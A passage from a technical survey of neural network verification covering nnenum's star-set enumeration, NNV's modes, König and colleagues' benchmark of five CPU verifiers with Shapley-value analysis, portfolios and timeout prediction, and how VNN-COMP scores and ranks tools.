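which requires no LP. nnenum keeps a zonotope alongside each star and passes it through the same layers, but leaves out the inequalities from the splits. The zonotope therefore always contains the star. If every value of z in the zonotope has the same sign, the neuron is stable, and nnenum only solves an LP if both signs remain possible. It also checks all neurons of a layer before splitting any of them, since a neuron that is stable in a set is stable in all its parts.

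The zonotope becomes loose because it ignores the splits. nnenum therefore shrinks its box after each split, using only the newest inequality. This doesn't always help. In the first triangle of the table above, x₁ is never negative, but neither z₁ ≥ 0 nor z₂ ≥ 0 alone shrinks the square, because each leaves a half that still touches all four sides. A variant that uses all the inequalities together finds x₁ ≥ 0, but it must solve two LPs per input variable. The simpler variant was faster on ACAS Xu.

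Bak and colleagues added these techniques one after another and timed each version, with a ten-minute limit. The table shows the times in seconds for three ACAS Xu instances.

| Version | φ₃, network 3-2 (holds) | φ₁, network 1-1 (holds) | φ₂, network 4-5 (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer | 578 | timeout | timeout |
| Depth-first | 537 | timeout | 470 |
| Smallest and largest z | 226 | 399 | 239 |
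| One actual input | 117 | 166 | 97 |
| Zonotope | 53 | 159 | 94 |
| Whole layer checked first | 40 | 129 | 71 |
| Shrinking the zonotope | 36 | 50 | 27 |
| 12 threads | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The zonotope halved the time for φ₃ but hardly helped with the other two instances until nnenum also shrank it. Without shrinking, the zonotope was probably too loose to determine the signs of many neuron inputs in those two instances.

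The full test covered properties φ₁ to φ₄ on all 45 networks, or 180 instances. The layer-by-layer version settled only the 90 instances of φ₃ and φ₄. Depth-first search settled 34 more, all violations of φ₂, which is consistent with depth-first search reaching violations sooner. With all the techniques on a single thread, nnenum settled 166 instances. With 12 threads on a six-core laptop, it settled all 180, the slowest in 408 seconds.

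Each thread has its own list of sets, and when one runs out, the others move some of theirs to a common queue. For φ₂ on network 4-2, nnenum followed 484,555 paths, which took 655 seconds on one thread and about 15 seconds on a server with 48 cores. Because no path depends on another, doubling the number of cores roughly halved the time, up to the number of physical cores.

### Comparison with other tools on ACAS Xu

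Bak and colleagues ran three other verifiers on the same laptop with the same time limit. The table shows how many of each property's 45 instances each tool settled.

| Tool | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ | φ₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum, 12 threads | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Neurify | 45 | 38 | 45 | 45 |
| Marabou, 12 workers | 15 | 24 | 32 | 41 |
| NNV, exact mode | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

nnenum settled the most instances, but Neurify was usually faster when it finished. On φ₁, Neurify was the clear winner. This property requires an output to stay below 1,500, and on network 1-1 the output never even reaches 1. Neurify's coarse bounds proved this in 0.1 seconds, while nnenum took 10 seconds to follow every path. On φ₂ to φ₄, nnenum was generally faster for instances that took more than about two seconds. For φ₃ on network 3-6, it took 1 second and Neurify 151.

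Bak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted their techniques too closely to ACAS Xu, the only benchmark in the study. The comparison still shows that speed depends heavily on the implementation. For φ₉, nnenum and NNV followed the same 338,600 paths, but nnenum took 88 seconds and NNV took 12,576. Neurify took 393 seconds, so comparing it with NNV alone would have suggested that enumeration was slower.

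### Over-approximation first, exact splits on failure

Enumeration wastes time on properties that a coarse bound could prove. A verifier can instead keep a single star and enclose each unstable ReLU in its triangle. The existing α no longer determine the neuron's output, so the verifier introduces a new variable for it and adds the three sides of the triangle to P as inequalities. On the small network, this single star gives the triangle bound of 3.

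In *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak (2020) notes that neither splitting nor the triangle over-approximation is always best. NNV's single-star mode could prove only 68 of the 180 ACAS Xu instances. Bak's follow-up paper, *nnenum* (2021), combines the two approaches. The tool first tries to prove the property with fast over-approximations. If that fails, it splits a ReLU and tries the over-approximation again on both parts.

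For y ≤ 2.5 on the small network, this gives the same tree as branch and bound with ReLU splits, so the two families differ little in this mode.

A direct implementation of this idea made the tool slower, which Bak attributes to a cascade of over-approximation errors. Such a cascade can start at the neuron with input 2.5 − y, which is always active but looks unstable under the triangle bound on y. The verifier therefore encloses this neuron in a triangle too, and the extra looseness passes to the next layer. With Bak's optimisations, nnenum outperformed all other tools on ACAS Xu in the 2020 competition, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

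Later versions of nnenum use more kinds of bounds. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists three types of zonotope alongside the triangle stars. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, nnenum's developers state that by 2025 it also had preliminary support for linear bounds similar to CROWN's.

### Convolutional layers and their memory cost

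A convolution is an affine function, so a star set can pass through it exactly. The difficulty is the size of W as an ordinary matrix. ImageStar avoids building this matrix by storing the centre and each basis vector as an image and applying the filters to them directly. Average pooling works the same way. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, is not affine, but ReLUs can express it, since

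max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

In 2022, nnenum began converting max-pooling layers into several ReLU layers, which let it analyse networks such as VGGNet, a large image classifier.

The centre and every basis image have one number per neuron of the current layer. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image can change, a star needs one centre and 784 basis images. After a layer with 32 filters of size 3×3, the star holds 785 × 21,632, or about 17 million numbers, which take up 136 MB in double precision. In exact mode, each split can add another star, while approximate mode keeps a single star but adds a basis image for every unstable neuron.

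VGG-16 takes colour images with 150,528 input values, and its first layer has about 3.2 million neurons. One star after that layer would need almost 4 TB of memory if every input value could change, but only about 280 MB if ten could. Memory use therefore depends at least as much on how many input values can change as on the size of the network.

Most of the numbers in an early layer are zero. One pixel affects at most nine neurons per 3×3 filter, so in the MNIST example fewer than 250,000 of the 17 million numbers can be nonzero. In deeper layers, each pixel affects more neurons, so the share of zeros falls. The 2026 version of nnenum uses less memory for sparse transformations such as convolutions, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

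That version also supports some residual connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. Star sets can represent this sum exactly because the values of both layers are functions of the same α. The verifier can add the two centres and the two basis matrices and keep the later star's P. Interval arithmetic would instead treat the two layers as independent.

### NNV, from coarse to exact

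NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, contains the original implementation of star-set enumeration. *NNV* (2020) presents an exact mode, which splits at unstable ReLUs, and an approximate mode, which keeps one star and also handles curved activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. The paper also tests several modes on φ₃ and φ₄ with four cores.

| Mode | φ₃: settled of 45 | φ₃: total time | φ₄: settled of 45 | φ₄: total time |
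|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 2 | 3 s | 1 | 5 s |
| Approximate star | 29 | 52 s | 32 | 19 s |
| Exact star | 45 | 1,371 s | 45 | 470 s |

The exact mode took about 25 times as long as the approximate one, but it settled every instance and found three violations of each property. *NNV* reports that Reluplex took 20.7 times as long as the exact mode on φ₃.

In the competition, NNV combines modes of increasing precision. It first runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a coarse over-approximation with star sets, then a tighter one that uses zonotopes to solve fewer LPs, and finally, where possible, the exact sets. Its developers choose the starting point for each benchmark based on the size of the network and its input. All steps run on the CPU.

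Only the exact mode is complete, and only for piecewise linear networks, such as those with ReLU and max pooling. The over-approximations are sound but incomplete, and the sampling step can only find violations.

For larger networks, NNV has another mode based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses sample outputs to calculate a region that contains a new output with a chosen probability. This is NNV's only mode that uses a GPU. Its guarantees are only probabilistic, so a property can be false even when a guarantee covers 99% of inputs. On the small network, for example, the property y ≤ 1.99 is false, but only about one in 400 inputs in the square violates it. n2v, an open-source Python successor to NNV that entered the competition in 2026, also offers exact, approximate and probabilistic modes.

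### When the number of pieces explodes

Enumeration works well when the network has few inputs and the input set crosses few pieces. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons, which have 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible on/off patterns. But the network has only five inputs, so these neurons can cut the input space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. With 50 inputs or more, all 2⁵⁰ patterns can occur.

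Propagating exact sets can be slow even for a network with five inputs if the input set is large. Property φ₇ covers the entire input space of its network. nnenum took 5,948 seconds and followed hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation, while Neurify took 804 seconds.

Bak and colleagues also ran the exact mode on image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs. It succeeded when the allowed perturbation was small enough, but they consider enumeration the wrong approach for such networks and recommend over-approximation with refinement. On the small convolutional network that MIPVerify mostly settled without branching, an average image could require enumerating up to 2¹²¹ pieces.

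## Which CPU verifier solves the most under equal conditions?

Developers usually test a new verifier on a few networks, some of which they made for that test, and often don't explain how they chose the tools they compared it with. As a result, the developers of several verifiers each claim that theirs is the best without comparing them directly. König and colleagues made this complaint in 2023 and tested five CPU verifiers on the same instances, with the same processor and time limit.

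VeriNet solved the most instances, 3,777 of 7,900. About 30% of these came from networks with curved activation functions, where it had almost no competition. On ReLU networks, which all five tools support, VeriNet and nnenum solved nearly the same number of instances for MNIST, and Neurify solved the most for CIFAR-10.

### The set-up

The study used 79 image classifiers from public repositories, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. For each network, König and colleagues sampled 100 images and checked whether the network was robust at ε = 0.012. Each run was limited to one processor core, 3,600 seconds and 3 GB of memory. The machines had 32 cores and 94 GB each, so 3 GB is roughly one core's share. The experiment took 1.69 years of CPU time.

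All tools ran with their default settings. Most verifiers have dozens of settings, and König and colleagues wanted to know how well the tools perform for users who lack the expertise to tune them. In the annual competition, by contrast, developers see the benchmarks beforehand and can adapt their tools.

A verifier qualified if it had finished in the top five of VNN-COMP 2021 or if DNNV supported it. DNNV translates a network and a property into each verifier's input format and checks every counterexample by running the network on it. The five verifiers were BaBSB, Marabou, Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet.

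The study tested no MILP verifiers, so it can't rank that family. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, lists MIPVerify among the candidates but excludes it because DNNV could not run robustness properties on it. Venus isn't on the list.

### What each verifier solved

Each dataset had 25 ReLU networks without max pooling, which gives 2,500 instances.

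| Verifier | MNIST: solved | MNIST: average time | CIFAR-10: solved | CIFAR-10: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 263 s | 841 | 500 s |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 389 s | 76 | 3,337 s |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 1,801 s | 400 | 2,153 s |
| Neurify | 871 | 1,964 s | 915 | 235 s |
| BaBSB | 358 | 3,241 s | 307 | 2,924 s |

Of the MNIST instances, 1,913 were solved by at least one of the five tools and 42 by all five. Of the CIFAR-10 instances, 972 were solved by at least one tool and none by all five.

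The average times cover only instances that at least one tool solved, and a failure counts as 3,600 seconds, so a high average mostly reflects failures. Without failures, the average time per solved MNIST instance is about 7 seconds for Neurify, 52 for VeriNet, 98 for nnenum, 162 for Marabou and 1,700 for BaBSB. These averages don't rank the tools fairly by speed because each tool solved a different set of instances. However, König and colleagues also observed that Neurify was especially fast on the MNIST instances it could solve.

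Few of the tools could verify the other kinds of network.

| Network type | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh | VeriNet 556 of 600 | VeriNet 0 of 600 |
| Sigmoid | VeriNet 581 of 600, Marabou 0 | VeriNet 0 of 600, Marabou 0 |
| ReLU with max pooling | Marabou 5 of 400 | Marabou 0 of 100 |

A verifier's list of supported features doesn't reliably predict which instances it can solve. Marabou nominally supported sigmoid networks but solved none of the 1,200 sigmoid instances. VeriNet solved 95% of the tanh and sigmoid instances for MNIST but none of those for CIFAR-10.

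### Why instances stayed unsolved

The 2024 extension counts failures on the ReLU networks by reason. "Errors" means that the tool could not process the network or stopped with its own, often unexplained, message.

| Verifier | MNIST: errors | Timeouts | Out of memory | CIFAR-10: errors | Timeouts | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 0 | 697 | 4 | 1,400 | 59 | 200 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 746 | 1,400 | 0 | 1,024 |
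| Marabou | 0 | 906 | 593 | 1,400 | 300 | 400 |
| Neurify | 1,000 | 452 | 177 | 1,400 | 70 | 115 |
| BaBSB | 185 | 1,757 | 200 | 1,472 | 521 | 200 |

On CIFAR-10, every tool returned errors for at least 1,400 instances, which is the number that 14 of the 25 networks provide. The identical counts suggest that the same 14 networks caused the errors in every tool. If so, the tools could have solved at most 1,100 instances, and at least one tool solved 88% of them. The CIFAR-10 results would then reflect file compatibility as much as verification performance.

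Neurify's 1,000 errors on MNIST occurred because it accepts images only as arrays with two or four dimensions, and many of the MNIST networks expect three. The number of dimensions doesn't affect the mathematics, because a 28×28 image contains the same 784 numbers in each format. Neurify solved 58% of the other 1,500 instances, compared with 35% of the full set. VeriNet solved 72%, but that figure includes the ten networks that Neurify could not read, which may have been easier or harder than the rest.

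nnenum never timed out on these networks. It ran out of memory instead, so König and colleagues repeated the MNIST runs for nnenum and VeriNet with 30 GB. The memory failures disappeared, but nnenum now timed out on 667 instances, for a net gain of 79. VeriNet gained 54, although it had rarely run out of memory before. The gap between the two tools shrank from 45 instances to 20.

### Proofs and counterexamples

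The totals above count an instance as solved whether the verifier proves robustness (unsat) or finds a counterexample (sat). König and colleagues give two reasons for looking at proofs separately: several verifiers search for counterexamples mainly to stop early, and the usual measures of a network's robustness depend on the share of images with a proof. The extension reports the number of proofs, and subtracting it from the total gives the number of counterexamples.

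| Verifier | MNIST: proofs | MNIST: counterexamples | CIFAR-10: proofs | CIFAR-10: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 1,686 | 68 | 26 | 50 |
| VeriNet | 1,675 | 124 | 20 | 821 |
| Marabou | 995 | 6 | 6 | 394 |
| Neurify | 748 | 123 | 20 | 895 |
| BaBSB | 161 | 197 | 0 | 307 |

If only proofs count, nnenum ranks first on both datasets, though it leads by just 11 instances on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it ranks last overall with 76 solved instances, but it proved all 26 properties that any of the five tools proved.

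Neurify therefore ranks first on CIFAR-10 almost entirely because it finds counterexamples. Some of these may have required no search, since a misclassified image violates robustness without any change to its pixels. König and colleagues mention that the competition leaves out images that the network already misclassifies, but they describe no such step for their own sample.

The figures for BaBSB imply 197 counterexamples on MNIST, but the study counts only 169 sat instances for all five tools together. *Automated Machine Learning for Neural Network Verification*, König's 2025 doctoral thesis, notes that verifiers sometimes disagree about an instance and that the study counted such instances as unsat. This probably explains the discrepancy, and it would mean that at least 28 of BaBSB's sat answers are in dispute.

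### Marginal contribution and Shapley value

Totals don't show whether two verifiers solve the same instances. This matters to anyone who can run more than one tool, because a weak verifier that solves a few otherwise unsolved instances adds more than a strong one that duplicates another. König and colleagues measure this with two quantities. For a set V of verifiers, let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one of them solves. The marginal contribution of a verifier v is

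MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v),

which is the number of instances that only v solves.

In a hypothetical example, three verifiers attempt ten instances. All three solve three of them, A and B both solve four that C can't, only A solves one, and only C solves two. A therefore solves eight instances, B seven and C five. Ranking them by marginal contribution, the number of instances that no other verifier solves, puts C first with two, even though it has the lowest total. A has one and B has zero.

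However, B's value of 0 is misleading because it applies only when A is available. Without A, adding B to C raises the number of solved instances from five to nine. If A and B solved exactly the same instances, both would have a marginal contribution of 0, even though a good portfolio needs one of them.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, corrects for this by averaging each verifier's credit over every order in which the verifiers could join. In each order, a verifier gets credit for the instances it solves that no earlier verifier solves.

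| Order of joining | Credit for A | Credit for B | Credit for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

There are n! orders of n verifiers, but listing them all is unnecessary when the score is the number of solved instances. If k verifiers solve an instance, each is the first of those k to join in 1/k of the orders, so the Shapley value splits the instance equally among them. For A, this gives 4/2 + 3/3 + 1 = 4. The values always add up to the number of instances that at least one verifier solves, which is 10 here.

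For the ReLU networks, the study gives these values.

| Verifier | MNIST: marginal contribution | MNIST: Shapley value | CIFAR-10: marginal contribution | CIFAR-10: Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 16 | 618 | 31 | 330 |
| nnenum | 18 | 600 | 8 | 28 |
| Marabou | 20 | 312 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify | 26 | 265 | 119 | 411 |
| BaBSB | 23 | 118 | 0 | 86 |

On MNIST, VeriNet solved the most instances but had the lowest marginal contribution. BaBSB solved a fifth as many, including 23 that no other tool solved.

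König and colleagues mostly report marginal contributions as shares of their sum. Neurify's relative marginal contribution on MNIST is 0.25, which represents 26 of 2,500 instances, or 1%. They conclude that each tool solved a sizeable fraction of instances that no other tool could, but the five marginal contributions on MNIST total 103 instances, only 5% of those solved. On CIFAR-10 the share is 16%, mostly because of Neurify. A relative value can also be high when a tool solved few instances. Marabou's is 1.00 for MNIST networks with max pooling, where it solved five instances and no other tool ran.

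### Two verifiers with half the time each

A parallel portfolio exploits these differences, but a fair test must not give it extra computing time. König and colleagues therefore gave each verifier in a pair 1,800 seconds, so that the pair could use no more CPU time than a single verifier given 3,600 seconds. For each dataset, they paired the two verifiers with the highest Shapley values.

| Dataset | Pair | Better tool alone | Pair | Solved by any of the five |
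|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VeriNet and nnenum | 1,799 | 1,817 | 1,913 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neurify and VeriNet | 915 | 963 | 972 |

The pair solved 18 more instances on MNIST, a gain of 1%, and 48 more on CIFAR-10, a gain of 5%. Halving the time limit did little harm because most successful runs finish early. Running the pair on two cores would also give an answer within half an hour instead of an hour, though it may need twice the memory.

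Both gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because König and colleagues chose each pair on the same instances they used to measure it, and a new set of networks might favour another pair. On MNIST, the gain is also smaller than the 54 instances VeriNet gained with more memory.

### Nine radii instead of one

The 2023 study used a single value of ε. The extension repeats the runs for nine values from 0.004 to 0.04, which gives 22,500 ReLU instances per dataset. It also adds three GPU verifiers, the best of which solved more than any CPU tool on both datasets. The work took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

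| Verifier | MNIST: solved | MNIST: marginal contribution | CIFAR-10: solved | CIFAR-10: marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 15,800 | 411 | 7,674 | 365 |
| nnenum | 15,144 | 288 | 744 | 61 |
| Marabou | 9,457 | 784 | 3,651 | 8 |
| Neurify | 8,206 | 212 | 8,173 | 1,059 |
| BaBSB | 3,716 | 103 | 2,690 | 0 |

Over all nine radii, the tools rank in the same order by total instances solved as at ε = 0.012 on both datasets. On MNIST, Marabou solved only 20 instances at ε = 0.012 that no other CPU tool could, but over all nine radii it solved 784 such instances, more than any other tool. Its marginal contribution rises steeply with ε while the others' fall. Most of the tools solve far more instances than Marabou at small radii, but it keeps up with or overtakes them at large radii.

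Nearly all of Marabou's MNIST answers, 9,290 of 9,457, are proofs. König and colleagues found that its contribution grew further when only proofs counted, while VeriNet's fell sharply. Adding Marabou to a portfolio would therefore help a user who needs proofs at large radii more than the ranking at ε = 0.012 suggests. nnenum still had the most proofs over all nine radii, with 14,601 on MNIST and 223 on CIFAR-10, compared with 14,317 and 177 for VeriNet.

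On CIFAR-10, changing the perturbation radius made little difference to the verifiers' relative contributions. On MNIST, König and colleagues also ran nnenum and VeriNet at ε = 0.2, far above the other nine values, and report that each tool still solved instances the other could not.

### The 2022 competition, instance by instance

König and colleagues applied the same measures to the results of VNN-COMP 2022, where developers had tuned their own tools. They excluded CGDTest because it was incomplete and had given many wrong answers. The table covers the four CPU tools with the highest Shapley values in each of two categories. PeregriNN, VeraPak and Debona were other CPU entries that year.

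| Category | Verifier | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | nnenum | 411 | 1 | 105 |
| Fully connected | Marabou | 404 | 0 | 102 |
| Fully connected | PeregriNN | 397 | 2 | 102 |
| Fully connected | Debona | 339 | 3 | 82 |
| Convolutional and residual | Marabou | 122 | 91 | 106 |
| Convolutional and residual | VeraPak | 72 | 42 | 57 |
| Convolutional and residual | nnenum | 81 | 17 | 48 |
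| Convolutional and residual | PeregriNN | 57 | 0 | 28 |

König and colleagues see strong complementarity in both categories, and the results for convolutional and residual networks support this. The Shapley values for these networks add up to 239 solved instances, of which 150 were each solved by only one CPU tool. Marabou solved the most, but only about half of the 239. GPU tools failed on 36 of the instances Marabou solved.

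The case is much weaker for fully connected networks. The Shapley values of all the CPU entries add up to about 434 instances, and nnenum solved 411 of these. PeregriNN can therefore have solved at most about 23 that nnenum missed, although the paper states that each solved many instances that the other did not.

In a third category, for more complex networks, the CPU tools together solved only 24 instances. PeregriNN solved all 24 and nnenum solved 23, but nnenum was faster on most of them.

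### How equal were the conditions?

Every tool ran on a single core with the same memory and time, so nnenum and Marabou lost the advantage of being able to spread one instance over many cores. König and colleagues defend this setup by arguing that a user with many instances can run one on each core, which may be more efficient than running them one after another on all cores. That is reasonable for a large batch, but the results understate how well tools that parallelise effectively would do on a single hard instance with a deadline.

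DNNV also affected the results. It let König and colleagues run all the tools on the same network files, and they say it supports more network structures than any alternative. But its version of VeriNet lagged behind the standalone one, and they acknowledge that some of the errors might not occur in the standalone tools. VeriNet's totals may therefore be too low.

BaBSB's last place on MNIST is weak evidence about branch and bound in general. BaBSB suits networks with few inputs, whereas an MNIST image has 784 inputs and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The study did not include BaBSR, the related verifier for larger convolutional networks.

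The choice of networks matters at least as much. In the experiments that introduced Venus, Marabou solved none of 200 image instances, while here it solved 1,401 of 5,000. König and colleagues drew networks from seven sources for diversity, but 60 of the 79 come from the repository of one verifier, ERAN. Judging by their names, five of the CIFAR-10 networks are simplified copies of others in the set, and one name appears twice. Each network contributes 100 instances, so a tool that can read one more file format may gain 100 instances. The 45-instance gap between VeriNet and nnenum on MNIST could come from a single network.

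All the networks in the study classify images, and the only property tested is local robustness. König and colleagues argue that the findings apply more broadly because most verification tasks can be translated into robustness queries. However, translation doesn't add inputs, and the study includes no networks with only a few inputs, which are the ones where verifiers such as nnenum perform best.

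The tested versions are also several years old, and Marabou's developers have since made it faster. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a further gain from lookahead, in which the verifier examines the effects of possible splits before it chooses one. Filtered smart branching, which computes actual bounds for a few candidate splits, is a special case. Lookahead can also produce additional lemmas, facts that speed up the rest of the search. With lookahead, Marabou and α-β-CROWN solved up to 57% more instances. Among GPU tools, the extension tested β-CROWN, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes a successor that adds several later methods, including BICCOS's cuts.

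The study is therefore better evidence about how to compare verifiers than about which one to install today. Its main finding, that the ranking changes with the dataset, the radius and the kind of answer, doesn't depend on a particular version of the verifiers.

### Configuring a solver and building a portfolio

A portfolio can combine different verifiers or several configurations of one solver. The running time of MILP solvers depends heavily on their many settings. Automated algorithm configuration tries different settings on a set of training instances and keeps those that perform best.

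Verification instances differ so much that one configuration is rarely best for all of them. In 2022, König, Hoos and van Rijn therefore built a portfolio of complementary configurations that run in parallel on the same instance until one finishes. They applied it to MIPVerify and Venus, the kind of verifier that the benchmark study left out. König reports in his thesis that the method substantially reduced running time and solved more instances within the time limit.

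In the two-verifier portfolios, VeriNet and Neurify were complementary by chance, because separate teams had developed them with different methods. A configuration procedure can deliberately look for settings that work where the existing ones fail. It needs training instances similar to those the user wants to verify, and the time spent on configuration is only worthwhile if there are enough later instances.

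A 2026 paper by Kaulen and Hoos, cited in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), extends automated configuration from MILP solvers to α-β-CROWN, a verifier built around bound propagation.

### Stopping runs that will time out

A parallel portfolio always spends some of its time on tools that won't finish first, and it can run every tool to the time limit without getting an answer. Even a single verifier can lose most of its time to timeouts. On the MNIST networks, VeriNet spent more than 95% of its CPU time on instances it didn't solve. Its 697 timeouts took 697 hours, while its 1,799 solved instances took about 26 hours in total.

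In 2025, Kaulen, König and Hoos presented a classifier that predicts timeouts for branch-and-bound verifiers. It uses static features, which describe the instance before the search starts, and dynamic features, which describe how the search is progressing. If the classifier predicts that the verifier won't finish within the time limit, the run stops. König reports that the predictions were reliable for several leading verifiers and that stopping early substantially reduced computing time.

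Early stopping doesn't solve any additional instances by itself, and each run it stops by mistake loses an answer the verifier would have found. For VeriNet on MNIST, a perfect classifier could have saved almost 697 hours without losing any answers. A real classifier has to let each run continue for a while to collect dynamic features, and the user has to decide how certain a prediction must be before it ends a run. Stopping early doesn't make the verifier unsound, because a stopped run returns no verdict.

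Such features could also help choose a verifier for each instance, which would avoid running several at once. SAT solving has used such selectors for years. In the 2024 extension, König and colleagues wrote that they knew of no research on suitable features for neural network verification, but the timeout classifier has since provided some.

König's thesis applies a related idea to choosing the most robust of several candidate networks. A racing algorithm verifies the candidates on a few images at a time, starting with those most likely to be robust, and drops networks that are doing worse. On standard benchmarks, this reduced computation by up to two orders of magnitude compared with verifying every network on every image.

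## How does VNN-COMP measure and rank verifiers?

VNN-COMP gives verifiers points for correct answers and ranks them by their total across equally weighted benchmarks. Unlike in König and colleagues' study, developers tune their own tools and choose the type of machine, so a verifier's rank also reflects how well its team prepared.

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. The GPU verifier α-β-CROWN won with 2,344.0 of 2,400 possible points. The best entry on the CPU machine, SuperSimple, came ninth with 665.3 points, and it is not a complete verifier.

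### From a proposed benchmark to the final run

The proposer of a benchmark supplies the networks in ONNX, a common format for exchanging neural networks, and the properties in VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file lists the conditions a counterexample must meet. For the property y ≤ 2.5 of the small network, these would be the limits on x₁ and x₂ and the condition y > 2.5.

The proposer also sets a time limit for each instance. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the limits in one benchmark may total at most six hours, which allows six one-hour instances or 100 of 3.6 minutes. Two of the 24 main-track benchmarks exceeded this cap, with totals of 11.5 and 15 hours. Most limits are short. An ACAS Xu instance gets about 116 seconds and a sentence-classification instance gets 20, whereas König and colleagues allowed an hour. The competition therefore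 measures what a tool can settle within seconds or minutes on a large machine.

Developers know the benchmarks well before the final run. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled new benchmarks for 8 May, a vote for 29 May and the final tool scripts for 30 June, though teams ended up submitting their tools by mid-July. VNN-COMP asks proposers for a program that generates instances from a random seed, so that the organisers can draw new ones. Kaulen and colleagues state that in 2025 the developers chose their settings before the final test sets became public. Developers could therefore tune a tool to the networks and the type of property, but not to the individual instances.

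Each team writes scripts that install its tool and run it with a given network, property and time limit. The organisers run the scripts on rented Amazon (AWS) machines, and each team picks one of three machine types of equal cost.

| Machine | Virtual CPU cores | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |

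In 2026, ten tools used the g5 machine, three used the m5 and none used the p3. The organisers measure each tool's startup time on tiny networks and adjust the time limits accordingly. Startup took 0.9 seconds for nnenum and 10.9 seconds for ACT, a GPU entry from the University of New South Wales.

The teams that enter tools vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark with votes from at least half of the teams goes into the regular track, and one with fewer votes but at least one goes into the extended track. Each track has its own ranking. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six with 245. Unless stated otherwise, places and scores below refer to the regular track.

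This procedure gives developers some influence over what the competition measures, because they vote and may propose benchmarks. The α-β-CROWN team proposed at least four of the 24 regular benchmarks. Proposing a benchmark doesn't guarantee an advantage on it, though. On one of the four, which uses vision transformers, ACT solved all 200 instances and α-β-CROWN solved 123.

### How the points add up

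A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is sat or unsat, and a wrong answer costs 150. A timeout, a crash or the answer "unknown" earns nothing. If P(t, b) is the point total of tool t on benchmark b, the tool's final score is

score(t) = sum over all b of 100 · max(0, P(t, b)) / P_best(b),

where P_best(b) is the highest total of any tool on that benchmark. The best tool on each benchmark thus gets 100, and a tool with a negative total gets 0.

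Suppose three tools attempt a benchmark with 20 instances.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Points | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 27 |
| B | 15 | 0 | 5 | 150 | 100 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 14 | 60 | 40 |

Tool A solves the most instances but comes last because of one wrong answer. If it had answered "unknown" on the twentieth instance, it would have had 190 points and a score of 100, while B would have scored 79 and C 32. A's mistake thus also raises its competitors' scores. In 2026, one wrong answer also put α-β-CROWN behind Vibecheck on a benchmark designed to expose unsound verifiers. α-β-CROWN had 440 points from 59 correct answers and one wrong one, while Vibecheck had 530 points from 53 correct answers.

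With these numbers, a tool that guesses gains on average if each guess is correct with probability p and

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0, or p > 15/16.

An answer that is 95% likely to be correct is therefore worth giving, even without a proof.

A wrong answer lowers the final score more on a small benchmark than on a large one. Among the regular benchmarks of 2026, the smallest had 12 instances and the largest, the sentence classifiers, had 1,080. A perfect tool gets 120 points on the smallest, and a single wrong answer erases its whole score on that benchmark. On the largest, where the best tools had 10,800 points, a wrong answer lowers the final score by 1.4 points. A correct answer also counts for more on a small benchmark. It was worth 8.3 points of the final score on the smallest, about 90 times as much as the 0.09 points on the largest.

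Negative totals count as 0, which also limits the penalty for wrong answers. In 2024, Marabou gave 675 correct and 402 wrong answers on the sentence classifiers, for a total of −53,550 points. It scored 0 on that benchmark and still came third overall. Without the lower limit, it would have lost another 496 points and fallen behind nnenum.

Dividing by the best tool's total also means that a third tool can reverse the order of two others. If tool A solves 10 instances of one benchmark and 4 of another, while B solves 8 and 6, B wins with 180 points (80 + 100) to A's 167 (100 + 67). If C then enters and solves none of the first benchmark but 12 instances of the second, A leads B with 133 points (100 + 33) to 130 (80 + 50), although A's and B's own results have not changed.

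For most instances, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a sat answer if the tool that reported it supplies a valid counterexample, and they count every unsat answer for that instance as wrong. A false unsat answer that no other tool refutes earns 10 points, the same as a correct one.

### How the rules have changed

The competition grew out of a 2019 workshop. According to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), it introduced standard file formats and hardware in 2021, and automated evaluation and a common counterexample format in 2022. After 2022, the organisers raised the penalty for a wrong answer to its present 150 points.

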